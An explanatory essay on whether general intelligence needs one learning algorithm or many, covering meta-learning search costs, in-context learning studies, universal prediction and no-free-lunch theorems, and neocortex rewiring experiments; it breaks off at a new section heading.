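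Suppose a run takes a month and a laboratory can do 1,000 runs at once. In ten years, it can complete 120 rounds. Choosing the best of 1,000 candidates gives about 10 bits of information, because 2¹⁰ is roughly 1,000. If the search records only which candidate won each round, it collects at most 1,200 bits, or 150 bytes, over those ten years. That might be enough to adjust a good design, but it is very little information for creating one.

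A search can do better than this by using more information than which candidate won, dropping bad candidates early, or using meta-gradients to adjust the whole rule after a short stretch of training. But a short stretch may not reveal a learner whose advantage appears only after a year.

Another way to save time is to keep what earlier learners knew. Byrnes replies that people would then have to design the store of knowledge so that one version could pass it to the next, and that this design already fixes much of how the system works. A commenter suggests letting evolution copy pieces of a trained brain into the offspring. Byrnes doubts this would go smoothly. If knowledge and the learning procedure are mixed together, a search can easily alter one while changing the other.

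In the most useful reply, a commenter agreed that progress in meta-learning had been weak and treated this as a modest reason to expect the fully automated approach to take longer. The commenter thought it might need about 10³³ operations with foreseeable algorithms instead of 10²⁸, which is very different from never happening.

The comment gives no calculation for either figure, so both are only informed guesses. The lower figure is 20 times the largest known training run, and the higher one is two million times that run. If training runs kept growing fivefold each year, they would reach the lower figure in about two years and the higher one in about nine.

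### The cost of an algorithm nobody understands

Even a successful search might produce a slow learner. Byrnes notes that programmers and compilers (software that translates code into instructions for a chip) give a program that sorts a list different operations from one that breaks a signal into frequencies, to suit each task. But two neural networks with the same design run nearly identical operations whatever they have learned, because nobody understands what their weights compute well enough to tailor the operations to it.

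If the learner needs to sort a list and nobody has planned for that, the network has to build a sorting method out of matrix multiplication. It could simply compare every item with every other. For 1,000 items, this takes about a million comparisons, while a good sorting program needs about 10,000. The ratio grows from 100 to 50,000 for a million items. Byrnes expects some parts of an AGI built this way to need many orders of magnitude more computation, in addition to the computation used by the search.

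One commenter expected the penalty to be far below a factor of ten for nearly any algorithm that people care about. Designers can choose a network whose basic operations suit the fastest hardware, and training can find ways to use those operations. For any two algorithms, the penalty need not exceed a factor of two, because a chip could include a circuit for each and leave one idle.

Byrnes answered that a plain recurrent network, which reads its input one step at a time, is badly suited to tree search or to storing and replaying thousands of past games. When people build networks that do these things better, he counts it as human design. The two sides are partly describing the same future, in which people choose a set of efficient operations and training decides how to combine them. A language model that can write and run a sorting program also avoids the penalty for sorting, since it doesn't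 have to sort with its weights. The penalty is therefore a good argument against searching with one fixed, unsuitable network, but a weak argument against search in general.

### Solving the problem twice

The last argument is about a network that starts with a lot of knowledge and can add to it without further training. Byrnes says this is the case where the analogy with evolution might work, but he sees two obstacles.

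One problem with relying on ordinary training is that knowing and learning compete. Suppose training rewards a network for reading a biology textbook and answering questions about it. The network can succeed by learning from the book or by already knowing biology, and the more it already knows, the less it gains from learning. Evolution avoided this problem because the genome is far too small to hold what an adult stores in the neocortex's more than 100 trillion connections.

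The other obstacle is that developers would need two solutions to the central problem of AGI. Gradient descent would have to build an understanding of the world in the weights, and a second, unknown algorithm would have to do the same in the network's temporary activity. Byrnes expects developers to get the first one working and then leave it running.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the second algorithm already existed, since GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, could read a few examples of a new task and then do it. He saw no reason for a system to have to edit its weights to learn something difficult, since it could write to an external memory instead. Its developers could also retrain it every few days or more.

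Byrnes doubted that such a memory would be enough. Someone who starts repairing bicycles soon knows thousands of connected facts about chains, gears and noises, and recalls the right one when it is needed, whereas a pile of notes gets harder to use as it grows. Another commenter also found it odd that a system might keep its English in its weights and its French somewhere else, but expected the inner learner to edit the weights too, using a rule that training had discovered.

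### How a network can learn from its prompt

Shah was describing in-context learning. A small regression problem, which means predicting a number from other numbers, shows how it can work. Suppose a prompt contains two examples, an input of 1 with output 3 and an input of 2 with output 6, followed by an input of 4 with no output. The hidden rule is to multiply by 3, so the answer is 12.

An ordinary program would keep a weight w, start it at 0 and improve it by gradient descent. With a step size of 0.1, the first step adds 0.1 × (1×3 + 2×6) = 1.5 to w, so the prediction for 4 becomes 6. The second step raises that prediction to 9.

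A trained network can get the same 6 without storing w anywhere. It multiplies each example's input by the new input, uses the result to weight that example's answer, and adds everything up:

0.1 × (3 × (1×4) + 6 × (2×4)) = 0.1 × (12 + 48) = 6

Attention, the central operation of a transformer, combines earlier parts of the input in much this way, weighting each part by how well it matches the current one. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald and others, 2023) showed that a single layer of simplified attention can carry out exactly one step of gradient descent on such a problem, and that several layers can carry out several steps. Small networks of this kind trained on regression closely matched this construction.

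The network's weights contain nothing about the number 3. In these experiments, every prompt has a new hidden rule, so memorizing answers is useless and the network has to learn how to learn. This removes Byrnes's first obstacle, but only because the researchers designed the tasks that way. Garg, Tsipras and others had already trained ordinary transformers like this in *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). On new linear rules with 20 inputs, the transformers' predictions were about as accurate as those of least squares, the standard method for the problem.

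### Is it really gradient descent?

Good predictions don't reveal which algorithm a network uses, because several algorithms end at the same answer. The intermediate layers are more informative. The table shows the prediction for the example above after each step of gradient descent, and after each step of a version of Newton's method that uses only multiplication and addition:

| Step | Gradient descent | Newton's method |
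|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 9 | 9 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 11.25 |
| 4 | 11.25 | 11.95 |

Gradient descent halves the remaining error with each step. Newton's method squares the fraction that remains, so its error soon becomes smaller. Fu, Chen and others read out predictions from successive layers of trained transformers and found that the predictions improved at the rate of Newton's method. Each middle layer improved them about as much as three steps of Newton's method, and gradient descent would have needed far more steps to match that.

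Akyürek and others, in *What Learning Algorithm Is In-Context Learning?* (2022), found that a transformer's predictions resembled those of different standard methods depending on its depth and the noise in the data. Even von Oswald's deeper networks improved on plain gradient descent by first transforming the data. So there is good evidence that small transformers trained on regression fit the examples by some step-by-step method, but "gradient descent" is too specific a name for it.

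The evidence for large language models is much weaker. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi compared in-context learning with actual gradient descent in a language model trained on ordinary text, and the two behaved differently. For example, reordering the examples can change the model's answer in in-context learning, whereas gradient descent that uses all the examples at once gives the same result in any order. They also objected that the earlier constructions relied on weights unlike those of real language models.

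This doesn't show that language models fail to learn from their prompts. A model given a prompt of translated words, for example, might learn a new rule, or it might only identify which of its existing skills to use. Both improve its answers, but only the first is learning in the sense that matters for general intelligence.

### When does a general learner form?

In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022), Kirsch, Harrison and others tested what makes the difference. They made new tasks from images of handwritten digits. For each task, they scrambled all the images in the same random way and reassigned the labels. The ten labels alone can be rearranged in about 3.6 million ways. A transformer saw a series of labeled examples from one task and had to classify the next image.

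The network memorized its training tasks when there were few of them, but a large enough network trained on many tasks learned to classify images from tasks it had never seen, including some from other image collections. The change was fairly abrupt and often followed a long period of training with no visible progress. How well the network learned depended more on how much information it could hold while reading the examples than on its number of weights. AutoML-Zero's programs had also shifted from memorizing to learning when Real and colleagues gave them more tasks.

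These experiments belong partly to the second route, because researchers chose tasks that could only reward learning and used gradient descent as the outer loop, much as Clune had proposed for his second kind of learned algorithm. Language models are the real example of ordinary training, because their developers set out to predict text. Ordinary text also rewards learning to some extent, since a model has to use the earlier pages of a document about an unfamiliar person or an invented game to understand the rest.

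But Byrnes's worry about knowing and learning has experimental support too. Singh, Chan and others reported in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023) that in-context learning sometimes appeared during training and later faded as the network came to rely on what its weights had stored, even while its training error kept falling. Penalizing large weights helped preserve the ability, which fits Byrnes's point that a limit on stored knowledge encourages learning. These were small networks trained on artificial tasks, so the same may not happen in a large language model.

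### Learning that lasts

In-context learning doesn't change a model's weights, so a model that works out a new rule from its prompt starts the next conversation without that rule unless something has saved it.

Pope disputes a forecast that training will create an inner learner that improves much faster than training can improve it, much as human civilization advanced faster than evolution. People can build on what they learned last year and on what others wrote down. An inner learner that loses everything at the end of a run can do this only with outside help.

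Saved notes are the simplest help, and they work better for facts and instructions than for new skills. Developers can also turn what a model has read into changes to its weights. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Zweiger, Pari and others had a model write study notes on a passage, train on them and then answer questions without seeing the passage. The model answered 33.5% of questions correctly after training on the passage alone, and 47% once it had learned by reinforcement which notes helped. When it studied one passage after another, however, it did worse on the earlier ones because of catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old.

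*Nested Learning* (2025), by Behrouz and others at Google, compares a trained language model to a patient who can't form new long-term memories. It proposes networks in which some parts change quickly and others slowly, with no single boundary between learning in the context and learning in the weights. Such a system would fail Byrnes's third condition, because its outer algorithm would never stop running. It would also match much of what Shah expected, because the network would do some of its learning by rules that training had shaped.

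An outer search might supply the missing part. Clune describes networks in which some neurons control how fast other connections learn, so the network can keep an old skill while learning a new one. His group trained such a network to learn 600 tasks in a row, over more than 9,000 updates to its weights, with much less forgetting than usual. Each task only added one more kind of handwritten character to recognize.

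## Does theory say that general intelligence has one algorithm?

People, an outer search and ordinary training might all arrive at the same learning algorithm, or each might find a different one. Theorists have described a single learner that could in principle master any task with computable rules. They have also proved that no learner beats any other on average when every possible problem is equally likely. Both results are correct, but how far they apply to general intelligence depends on how much computation a learner can use and on what counts as a different algorithm.

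### When are two algorithms the same?

Insertion sort and mergesort both put a list in order. Insertion sort takes one item at a time and slides it into place among the items it has already sorted. Mergesort merges single items into sorted pairs, the pairs into sorted fours, and so on. For 1,000 items in random order, insertion sort makes about 250,000 comparisons and mergesort makes fewer than 10,000.

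Whether they are the same algorithm depends on the standard:

| Standard | Insertion sort and mergesort | Two general learners |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | Same | Same only if they always draw the same conclusions from the same data |
| Same steps | Different | Same only if they process the data in the same way |
| Cheap conversion | Same for ten items, different for a million | Same if each can do the other's job with slightly more data or computation |
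| Same scaling | Different, because insertion sort's comparisons grow with the square of the list's length | Same if their performance improves at the same rate as data and computation grow |

*Execution traces and reduction sequences* (2023) uses a version of the "same steps" standard, defining an algorithm as a set of records of what a program does as it runs. But many people apply a looser standard. Euclid found the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeated subtraction, while modern textbooks usually use division instead. Most mathematicians call both versions the Euclidean algorithm, even though the steps differ.

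In *When are two algorithms the same?*, Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008) argue that no precise definition can capture what people mean by "the same algorithm". One reason is that the answer depends on the purpose of the comparison. A programmer writing software for a small device may treat two programs as different because one needs more memory, while a mathematician using the underlying idea in a proof may treat them as the same.

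The other reason is that small changes add up. Blass sorts exam papers by dividing them into small stacks, using insertion sort on each stack and then merging the stacks in pairs. With 64 papers, he would make 16 stacks of four. Stacks of one paper would make this pure mergesort, and a single stack of 64 would make it pure insertion sort. Six doublings of the stack size lead from one to the other, and each doubling hardly seems to create a new algorithm. But if each version is the same algorithm as the next, then insertion sort is the same as mergesort, which few people would accept.

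Whether several essentially different algorithms could each be enough for general intelligence therefore depends on the standard for counting two algorithms as the same. If their outputs or steps have to match exactly, the answer is almost certainly yes, but it is not very informative. Two people can draw different conclusions from the same evidence, and a programmer can change many steps of a learning procedure without making it noticeably worse.

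Efficient conversion and scaling are more useful standards here because they concern what a learner can achieve with limited resources. Under efficient conversion, there is only one algorithm if every successful learner could imitate the others without much loss. Under scaling, two learners count as the same algorithm if the first always needs three times as much data as the second, but not if it needs the square of the amount the second needs.

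### A predictor for everything

The best theoretical case for a single algorithm comes from Ray Solomonoff, who worked out a universal method of prediction in 1964. It considers every program that could have produced the data so far, and gives a program of ℓ bits a weight of 2^−ℓ. Each additional bit halves the weight, so simpler explanations count for more. The total weight behind a sequence x is

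M(x) = Σ 2^−ℓ(p)

where the sum covers every program p whose output begins with x. To predict the next digit, the method compares M for the sequence followed by 0 with M for the sequence followed by 1.

Suppose the data are 010101 and only two programs fit. A 10-bit program repeats 01 forever, and a 13-bit program prints 010101 and then only 1s. Their weights are 1/1,024 and 1/8,192, a ratio of 8 to 1, so the predicted chance that the next digit is 0 is 8/9, or about 89%. If a 0 appears, the longer program is ruled out. Infinitely many programs really fit any data, but the principle is the same.

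This method needs very little data. Suppose a 100-bit program generates the sequence and the predictor always picks the digit with more weight behind it. Each mistake eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The total weight starts at no more than 1, and the true program always keeps its weight of 2^−100, so the predictor can make at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

The lengths depend on the programming language, so there is one such predictor for each language. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, note that changing the language changes the complexity of any string by at most a fixed amount. If a translator between two languages takes 1,000 bits, switching languages raises the limit on mistakes by at most 1,000. That increase hardly matters over a long enough sequence, and all these predictors count as one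 algorithm if the standard is that converting between them takes little data. The choice of language can still matter a great deal when there is little data to learn from.

Hutter (2003) extends the method from prediction to action in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. His agent, AIXI, treats every program as a possible world and keeps those that fit its experience. It then chooses the action with the highest expected future reward, giving more weight to worlds with shorter programs. Hutter's only assumption about the real environment is that it follows a computable probability distribution. He argues that AIXI is the most intelligent unbiased agent possible.

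### The cost of universality

Neither Solomonoff's predictor nor AIXI can run on a computer, because both depend on which programs will eventually produce more output, and no program can determine that in every case. Hutter therefore designed a computable version of AIXI, called AIXItl, which considers only programs up to l bits long that run for at most time t. It needs computation on the order of t × 2^l.

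The same factor appears in Leonid Levin's 1973 universal search, which works on problems whose answers are easy to check, such as factoring a large number. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* describes how the search runs all programs in parallel, gives each ℓ-bit program a 2^−ℓ share of the time, and stops when one produces a correct answer. The search needs no knowledge of the problem, and it takes at most about 2^ℓ times as long as any ℓ-bit program that solves it.

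For a program that would solve the problem in one second, this comes to:

| Length of program | Slowdown | Time to find the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 17 minutes |
| 20 bits | 1 million | 12 days |
| 50 bits | 10¹⁵ | 36 million years |
| 100 bits | 10³⁰ | 4 × 10²² years |

Even AutoML-Zero's best learner, whose operations alone take about 90 bits to list, is close to the bottom of the table. Evolution found it with far fewer evaluations than the 10²⁷ possible 90-bit strings. The comparison is loose because many other programs might have done as well. But evolution could also build on partly working programs, which Levin search cannot do.

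Prior knowledge can also shorten the search. *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability* (2011) gives a more general limit on the time Levin search takes, which is twice the solution's running time divided by the probability the searcher assigned to that solution in advance. If a 100-bit program solves a problem in one second, and experience with similar problems raises its probability from 2^−100 to one in a million, the search would find it within about 23 days. A universal learner's usefulness would then depend mostly on what it already knew, which the universal method does not supply.

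Hutter later found a way to remove the multiplying factor. According to *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017), Hutter's method takes five times as long as the fastest program with a provable time limit, plus additional terms, one of which is at least 40 × 2^(k+1), where k is the length in bits of the proof that the program works. For a 100-bit proof, that term is at least 10³² steps, so the method is almost as fast as the best program only on problems so large that 10³² steps are negligible.

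*An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* cites a theorem by Manuel Blum that some problems have no fastest algorithm, but an endless series of algorithms in which each is faster than the last and has longer code.

These results show that a single algorithm can be universal in principle, but not that one can be generally intelligent with a realistic amount of computation.

### No free lunch

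The usual theoretical case against a single algorithm is the "no free lunch" theorem, which Wolpert published for learning in the 1990s. Lattimore and Hutter give a simple version. There is a finite set of inputs and a finite set Y of labels, and every possible way of assigning labels to inputs is equally likely. A learner sees the correct labels of some inputs and guesses the rest. For every learner and every choice of training inputs, the expected share of wrong guesses is

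(|Y| − 1)/|Y|

where |Y| is the number of labels. With two labels, every learner is wrong half the time, which is no better than tossing a coin.

An example with three inputs, A, B and C, shows why. If each input is labeled 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions. Suppose two learners see the labels of A and B and have to guess the label of C. One guesses the same label as B, and the other guesses the opposite label.

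| Labels of A, B, C | Copying B | Reversing B |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 0, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 0, 1, 1 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 0 | right | wrong |
| 1, 0, 1 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 0 | wrong | right |
| 1, 1, 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner predicts C correctly for four of the eight functions, and no other rule would do better. Whatever labels A and B have, exactly two functions fit them, one with C = 0 and the other with C = 1, so any guess is right for one and wrong for the other.

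The tie covers the whole distribution of errors, not just the average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, imagine someone who guesses each morning whether breakfast will be tasty, based only on the previous days. Over three days there are eight possible histories and 128 possible prediction rules. Every rule makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three histories, two mistakes on three others, and three mistakes on the last.

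A similar theorem holds for search, where the aim is to find the input with the best score. Evolution does no better than random search when performance is averaged over all possible ways of assigning scores. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, points out that, on this same average, a method designed to go downhill is no better at finding low points than one designed to go uphill.

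The theorem also applies to a collection of specialized learners with a selector, so it is not an argument for using many of them. Wolpert imagines a scientist who tests several favorite learning algorithms on held-out data and uses whichever does best. The scientist's whole routine turns data into predictions, so it is itself a learning algorithm. A second scientist who deliberately uses the worst performer does just as well on average.

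### The world is not a uniform draw

The standard reply is that real problems are not equally likely. Lattimore and Hutter note that if they were, a sky that had been blue for 1,000 years would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue. Sterkenburg and Grünwald endorse an earlier criticism that treating all problems as equally likely amounts to assuming a universe in which learning is impossible.

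In the example with eight functions, suppose the two constant ones (0, 0, 0 and 1, 1, 1) each have a probability of 25% and the other six split the remaining 50% equally. Copying B is then right two thirds of the time, and reversing it is right one third of the time. The training labels are now informative because the functions are no longer equally likely.

Wolpert does not claim that the uniform assumption is true, but he argues that rejecting it doesn't show which learner to use. If 0, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 0 had the extra probability instead, reversing B would be right two thirds of the time. An algorithm does well when it matches the problems it is given, so preferring one algorithm means assuming something about those problems.

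Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that the burden is on Wolpert to justify the uniform assumption behind his claim that all algorithms are equivalent, and that he has not done so. They keep a weaker conclusion that doesn't need the assumption. Every algorithm that uses only data does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well, so no such algorithm is universal in the strictest sense.

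They add that many standard methods take a second input, a model, which limits or ranks the explanations to consider. The same general method can work with one model for speech and another for weather, though each model still has to be produced. This counts as two algorithms only if the model is considered part of the algorithm.

In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint explain that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions exactly when shuffling any function's outputs among its inputs always produces another function in the set. With three inputs and two possible outputs, 15 of the 255 possible sets of functions have this property, and the share becomes negligible for larger problems. They also think the sets people meet in practice are unlikely to have it. AutoML-Zero's tasks clearly did not, since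 evolution beat random search on them.

### How much structure does one learner need?

Real data do have much structure in common. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, measure structure by how far a program can compress the data. Almost no random data can be compressed much (at most one string in about 10³⁰ can be shortened by 100 bits), but the labels in many real datasets compress easily. Neural networks also tend to favor simple patterns, and a network designed for images could learn from tables of airline delays.

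A learner that prefers simple rules can still fail if its examples are unrepresentative. Lattimore and Hutter give an example with 16 inputs, the binary numbers from 0000 to 1111, in which the correct label is the first digit. Their learner chooses the simplest rule that fits its examples. If it sees only the first eight numbers, all labeled 0, it will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If the examples were chosen by tossing a coin, it would very likely find the right rule. They also prove that a learner can beat chance when simpler problems are more likely, but they call this result "extremely weak".

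The structure a single learner needs depends on whether data or computation is scarce. Suppose a specialist starts with 1,000 bits of facts about its field. If Solomonoff's predictor starts without them, the upper limit on its number of mistakes rises by about 1,000. In many fields, up to about 1,000 extra mistakes would matter little to a learner that sees millions of examples. But a blind search for the missing 1,000 bits could multiply the computation by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹.

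Encryption shows how far apart the two requirements can be. A short program with a 128-bit key can produce a long stream of digits that look random. The stream is simple in principle, so Solomonoff's predictor would soon get nearly every digit right, but nobody knows a practical way to do this when the program uses a good modern cipher.

A single learner can therefore be efficient only if the world is simple in a way it can discover gradually. Partial understanding has to help, as it did when learning turned Hinton and Nowlan's isolated peak into a slope. The same kinds of small improvement also have to work in most fields. If vision, language and planning each needed a different kind of search, a single learner would be much slower than a collection of specialists, even if short programs described all three. None of the theorems shows whether the real world meets these conditions.

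### One optimizer or many?

The essay *Is General Intelligence “Compact”?* frames this disagreement as two hypotheses. The compact hypothesis is that some efficient optimizers work across real-world problems without being composites of many narrow ones. The ensemble hypothesis is that a general optimizer of this kind either does not exist or would be hopelessly inefficient, so a general intelligence has to combine many narrow optimizers and choose among them. The essay classifies AIXI as a composite, even though a short formula describes it.

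If one compact algorithm makes all of a system's predictions, improving it in one field should help in the others. On the ensemble hypothesis, each field has its own predictor, so a better weather forecaster may be no better at chess. The essay's author therefore expects advances in AI to be slower and less rewarding if the ensemble hypothesis is true.

The author leans, without much confidence, towards the hypothesis that general intelligence is a collection of algorithms. One reason is that the human brain has specialized areas. The other is an argument from the no free lunch theorem that the less exploitable structure the world has, the more general intelligence should look like a collection.

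The theorem applies equally to collections of algorithms, so that conclusion does not follow from it. A commenter also objects that the amount of structure is a poor guide to whether specialists will do better. A landscape with one broad hill under a lot of noise has little structure to exploit, but a simple method that models the hill may be the best available. A flat plain with a hundred tall spikes has much more structure, but each spike needs separate treatment. Variety in the structure favors specialists, and a highly structured world can still be varied.

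A selector does not necessarily need much data. Goldblum and colleagues consider choosing the best of 100 million models by testing them all on 20,000 examples. With more than 99% probability, the chosen model's error on new data would be less than 3.4 percentage points above its error in the test. By the same formula, choosing from 10¹⁶ models would raise this limit only to about 4.6 points. The obstacle, as with Levin search, is computation, because all the models must be trained first. Goldblum and colleagues call the procedure impractical.

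### Does a builder of solvers count as one algorithm?

The commenter divides intelligent systems into three kinds instead of two. A system might apply a single process to every task, choose from a fixed set of specialized processes, or build specialized processes as it needs them. The essay's author replied that the ensemble hypothesis was mostly about the third kind, and that a fixed set would be impractical because there are too many possible problems.

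In a system that builds its own solvers, the learning algorithm is the builder and the solvers are what it has learned, so the two hypotheses disagree about how many builders there are. AlphaZero's chess network can't play Go well, but the same learning algorithm trained its chess and Go networks. A mind could likewise have many narrow skills that a single algorithm produced.

For the same reason, poor transfer between skills is weak evidence against a single learning algorithm. The commenter notes that even a system using one process for everything would have to learn facts about chess positions that are useless in Go. The author replied that a better builder would learn new fields faster but would not become more accurate in all the fields it already knew. That may be true, but faster learning in every new field is what we would expect from a better general learning algorithm.

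The answer is trivially yes if any single program counts as one algorithm, because a programmer can put a thousand unrelated solvers in one file and add a line that chooses between them. A reasonable test is whether a program that builds the solvers can be much shorter than the solvers combined. A thousand solvers of 10,000 bits each take 10 million bits. They share one algorithm in a useful sense if a builder of 50,000 bits can produce them all from experience, but not if the builder needs separate rules for each solver and is nearly as long as the whole collection.

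Many real systems would fall between these extremes. A builder might use one learning algorithm for movements (trial and error), another for facts (prediction) and a third for new words (imitation). Each algorithm would be more general than the skills it produced. Blass's method for sorting exam papers is a small example. He uses insertion sort for small stacks and merging for large ones, but most people would still call it one way of sorting.

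### Minsky and Domingos

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, made the best-known argument that intelligence has many parts in *The Society of Mind* (1986). He describes the mind as a large society of simple agents, none of which is intelligent alone. To build a tower of blocks, for example, one agent calls on others to find a block, pick it up and put it in place. Minsky argues that intelligence comes from the variety of the agents and how they work together, and he doubts that any single principle explains it.

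Most of Minsky's agents do things rather than learn them, so one learning algorithm could still produce such a society. But he also describes several ways of learning, such as merging examples into one description or keeping a list of descriptions that cannot be merged. On the question of composition, he therefore favors many learning algorithms.

In *The Master Algorithm* (2015), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos proposes that a single learning algorithm could derive all knowledge from data. He mainly asks whether such an algorithm exists, so he and Minsky disagree less directly than their titles suggest. Minsky could be right about the human mind even if Domingos is right that a machine could manage with one algorithm.

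Domingos does not think anyone has found it yet. He describes five schools of machine learning, each with a favorite method: logical rules, neural networks, evolution, probability, and comparison with similar cases. Each school solves a problem that the others handle badly, so he looks for an algorithm that unites all five. His partial attempt attaches numerical weights to logical rules, so that they can have exceptions, and uses methods from the other schools to learn the rules and weights. By the test of length, it would count as one algorithm only if the shared part handled most of the learning.

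## Does the brain run on one learning algorithm?

One of Domingos's arguments for a master algorithm is based on the brain. If the same tissue can learn to see, hear and speak by a single procedure, at least one very general learning algorithm exists and has already evolved. But the brain also has many visibly different parts, which fits Minsky's view better. The dispute is mostly about the neocortex, which people need for language, planning and most of perception.

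### One circuit, repeated

Vernon Mountcastle, a neurophysiologist at Johns Hopkins University, proposed in 1978 that the whole neocortex repeats one basic circuit. The areas for vision, touch, movement and language look alike under a microscope, with nearly the same layers, cell types and internal connections. Mountcastle inferred that they all do the same kind of work. In his view, one area handles vision and another movement because they have different connections to the rest of the nervous system.

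Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to brain research, made the idea famous in his book *On Intelligence* (2004). The review essay *How uniform is the neocortex?* quotes his version at length. Hawkins thinks a single algorithm finds patterns made of smaller patterns, just as words are made of syllables and syllables of letters. But Hawkins added the word "algorithm" to Mountcastle's idea. As Information Philosopher's *Vernon Mountcastle* points out, Mountcastle claimed only that different parts of the cortex process information in a similar way.

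"Similar" could mean several things. Marblestone and Karnofsky (2016), in *A lightly-edited email conversation between Adam Marblestone and Holden Karnofsky*, discuss three possibilities, which Marblestone, a neuroscientist, lists from least to most plausible:

- a common computation, so that every area processes its input in the same way from moment to moment
- a common learning rule, so that every area changes its connections in the same way, although the results may differ
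- a common interface, so that areas exchange signals in the same format, whatever happens inside them

The layers of an artificial network can learn to compute different things using the same learning rule. Backpropagation trains every layer, yet one may end up detecting edges and another telling dogs from cats. Listing the different things the cortex does therefore can't settle whether the brain uses one learning algorithm or many.

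### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If areas differ only in their connections, then giving an area new input should give it a new job. Mriganka Sur's group at MIT tested this in one-day-old ferrets. They destroyed one of the usual targets of the nerve fibers from the eyes and cut the fibers that carry sound signals to the auditory thalamus, the relay station for the auditory cortex. Fibers from the eyes then grew into the auditory thalamus, which sent visual signals on to the auditory cortex.

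Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, examined the result once the animals had grown up. Many cells in normal visual cortex respond best to lines at a particular angle. Cells that prefer similar angles sit together, and in places the preferred angles are arranged around a point like the blades of a pinwheel. The auditory cortex of the rewired ferrets developed the same kind of map. To compare the wiring, the team injected a dye at one spot and looked for the patches of cells that connect to it:

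| | Normal visual cortex | Rewired auditory cortex | Normal auditory cortex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to lines | Sharply tuned to angle | Equally sharply tuned | None |
| Pinwheel centers per square millimeter | 4.5 | 1.1 | None |
| Connected patches per injection | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Regularity of the connections | Highest | Intermediate | Lowest |

Visual input had therefore changed the wiring within the auditory cortex as well as the responses of its cells. The maps came from only four rewired ferrets and three normal ones, but the differences in wiring were large.

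In another experiment, the group tested whether ferrets could see with the rewired cortex, which a map of angles doesn't show. They rewired only one hemisphere and trained the ferrets, using the other hemisphere, to go to one side for a reward after a light and to the other side after a sound. Then they showed a light where only the rewired hemisphere could detect it, and the ferrets went to the side they had learned for light. When the researchers later destroyed the rewired auditory cortex, the ferrets mostly stopped responding to the light but still responded to sounds. The ferrets could also tell wide stripes from narrow ones through the rewired pathway, although their vision was less sharp than normal.

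This is good evidence that the auditory and visual areas share much of their learning machinery, but weaker evidence about the rest of the cortex. Marcus, Marblestone and Dean (2014) note in *Frequently Asked Questions for: The Atoms of Neural Computation* that both areas receive raw sensory input and may have similar circuits for recognizing patterns. They knew of no successful attempt to send visual input to an area as different as the prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning.

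In *Against cortical reorganisation*, Makin and Krakauer (2023) also doubt that the auditory cortex acquired a new ability. Noticing a light requires only a general ability to detect signals, which the auditory cortex already had. The test with stripes was harder, but the stripes differed in width, not angle, so the test doesn't show that the ferrets used their new map of angles.

The genes might instead contain a separate program for each sense. *How uniform is the neocortex?* compares this with stem cells, which start out alike and develop according to their surroundings. Visual signals might switch on a visual program wherever they arrive, and the ferret experiments can't rule this out. Reading is harder to explain this way, because writing is only about 5,000 years old and evolution has had little time to produce a program for reading it. Yet a patch of visual cortex in literate people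 responds strongly to written words, so some part of the cortex must be able to learn tasks it did not evolve for.

### Braille and the visual cortex

People blind from birth provide a test that needs no surgery. Brain scans show activity in their visual cortex when they read Braille. Activity alone doesn't show that reading depends on this area, so researchers disrupted it with magnetic pulses through the skull. In one experiment that Makin and Krakauer describe, pulses at the back of the head led to twice as many reading errors as pulses into the air. *A Functional Neuroimaging Study of Sound Localization* mentions a skilled Braille reader, blind from birth, who could no longer read after damage to this area on both sides of her brain, although her sense of touch was still normal.

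These results are strong evidence that the visual cortex contributes to reading, but its contribution may have little to do with touch. The pulses disrupted reading more when they targeted the visual cortex than the area that normally handles touch from the hand. Makin and Krakauer find this suspicious, since the touch area should still matter at least as much. In later experiments, pulses over the visual cortex also interfered with blind people's processing of word meanings. The pulses can affect connected areas too, so it is hard to be sure which area caused the errors.

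The visual cortex may take on touch even in people who can see. *Massive cortical reorganization in sighted Braille readers* reports that sighted adults who learned Braille by touch used their visual cortex to read it, including the patch that responds to written words. Magnetic pulses to that patch made their reading less accurate, so it may process words whichever sense they come from. Similarly, *Crossmodal plasticity and hearing capabilities following blindness* reports that areas that help sighted people locate things by sight help blind people locate them by sound.

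So areas often keep their usual job when they start receiving input from a different sense. Makin and Krakauer conclude that the cortex never contains general-purpose tissue that can take on any job, even in early life. In their view, blindness or injury strengthens abilities and connections that were already there. They point out that most babies who have a stroke are left with lasting disabilities, even though the healthy tissue around the damage might take over if it were general-purpose. Some children do recover normal language after damage to the left hemisphere, but the right hemisphere already takes part in language in healthy people.

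This is a good argument against the idea that any area can replace any other, but areas could share a learning rule without being interchangeable. Genes set up many of the long-range connections before birth, as Mountcastle accepted. An area connected to both the eyes and the language network is well placed to learn to read, while an area without those connections might fail even with the same learning rule.

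### Ten computations

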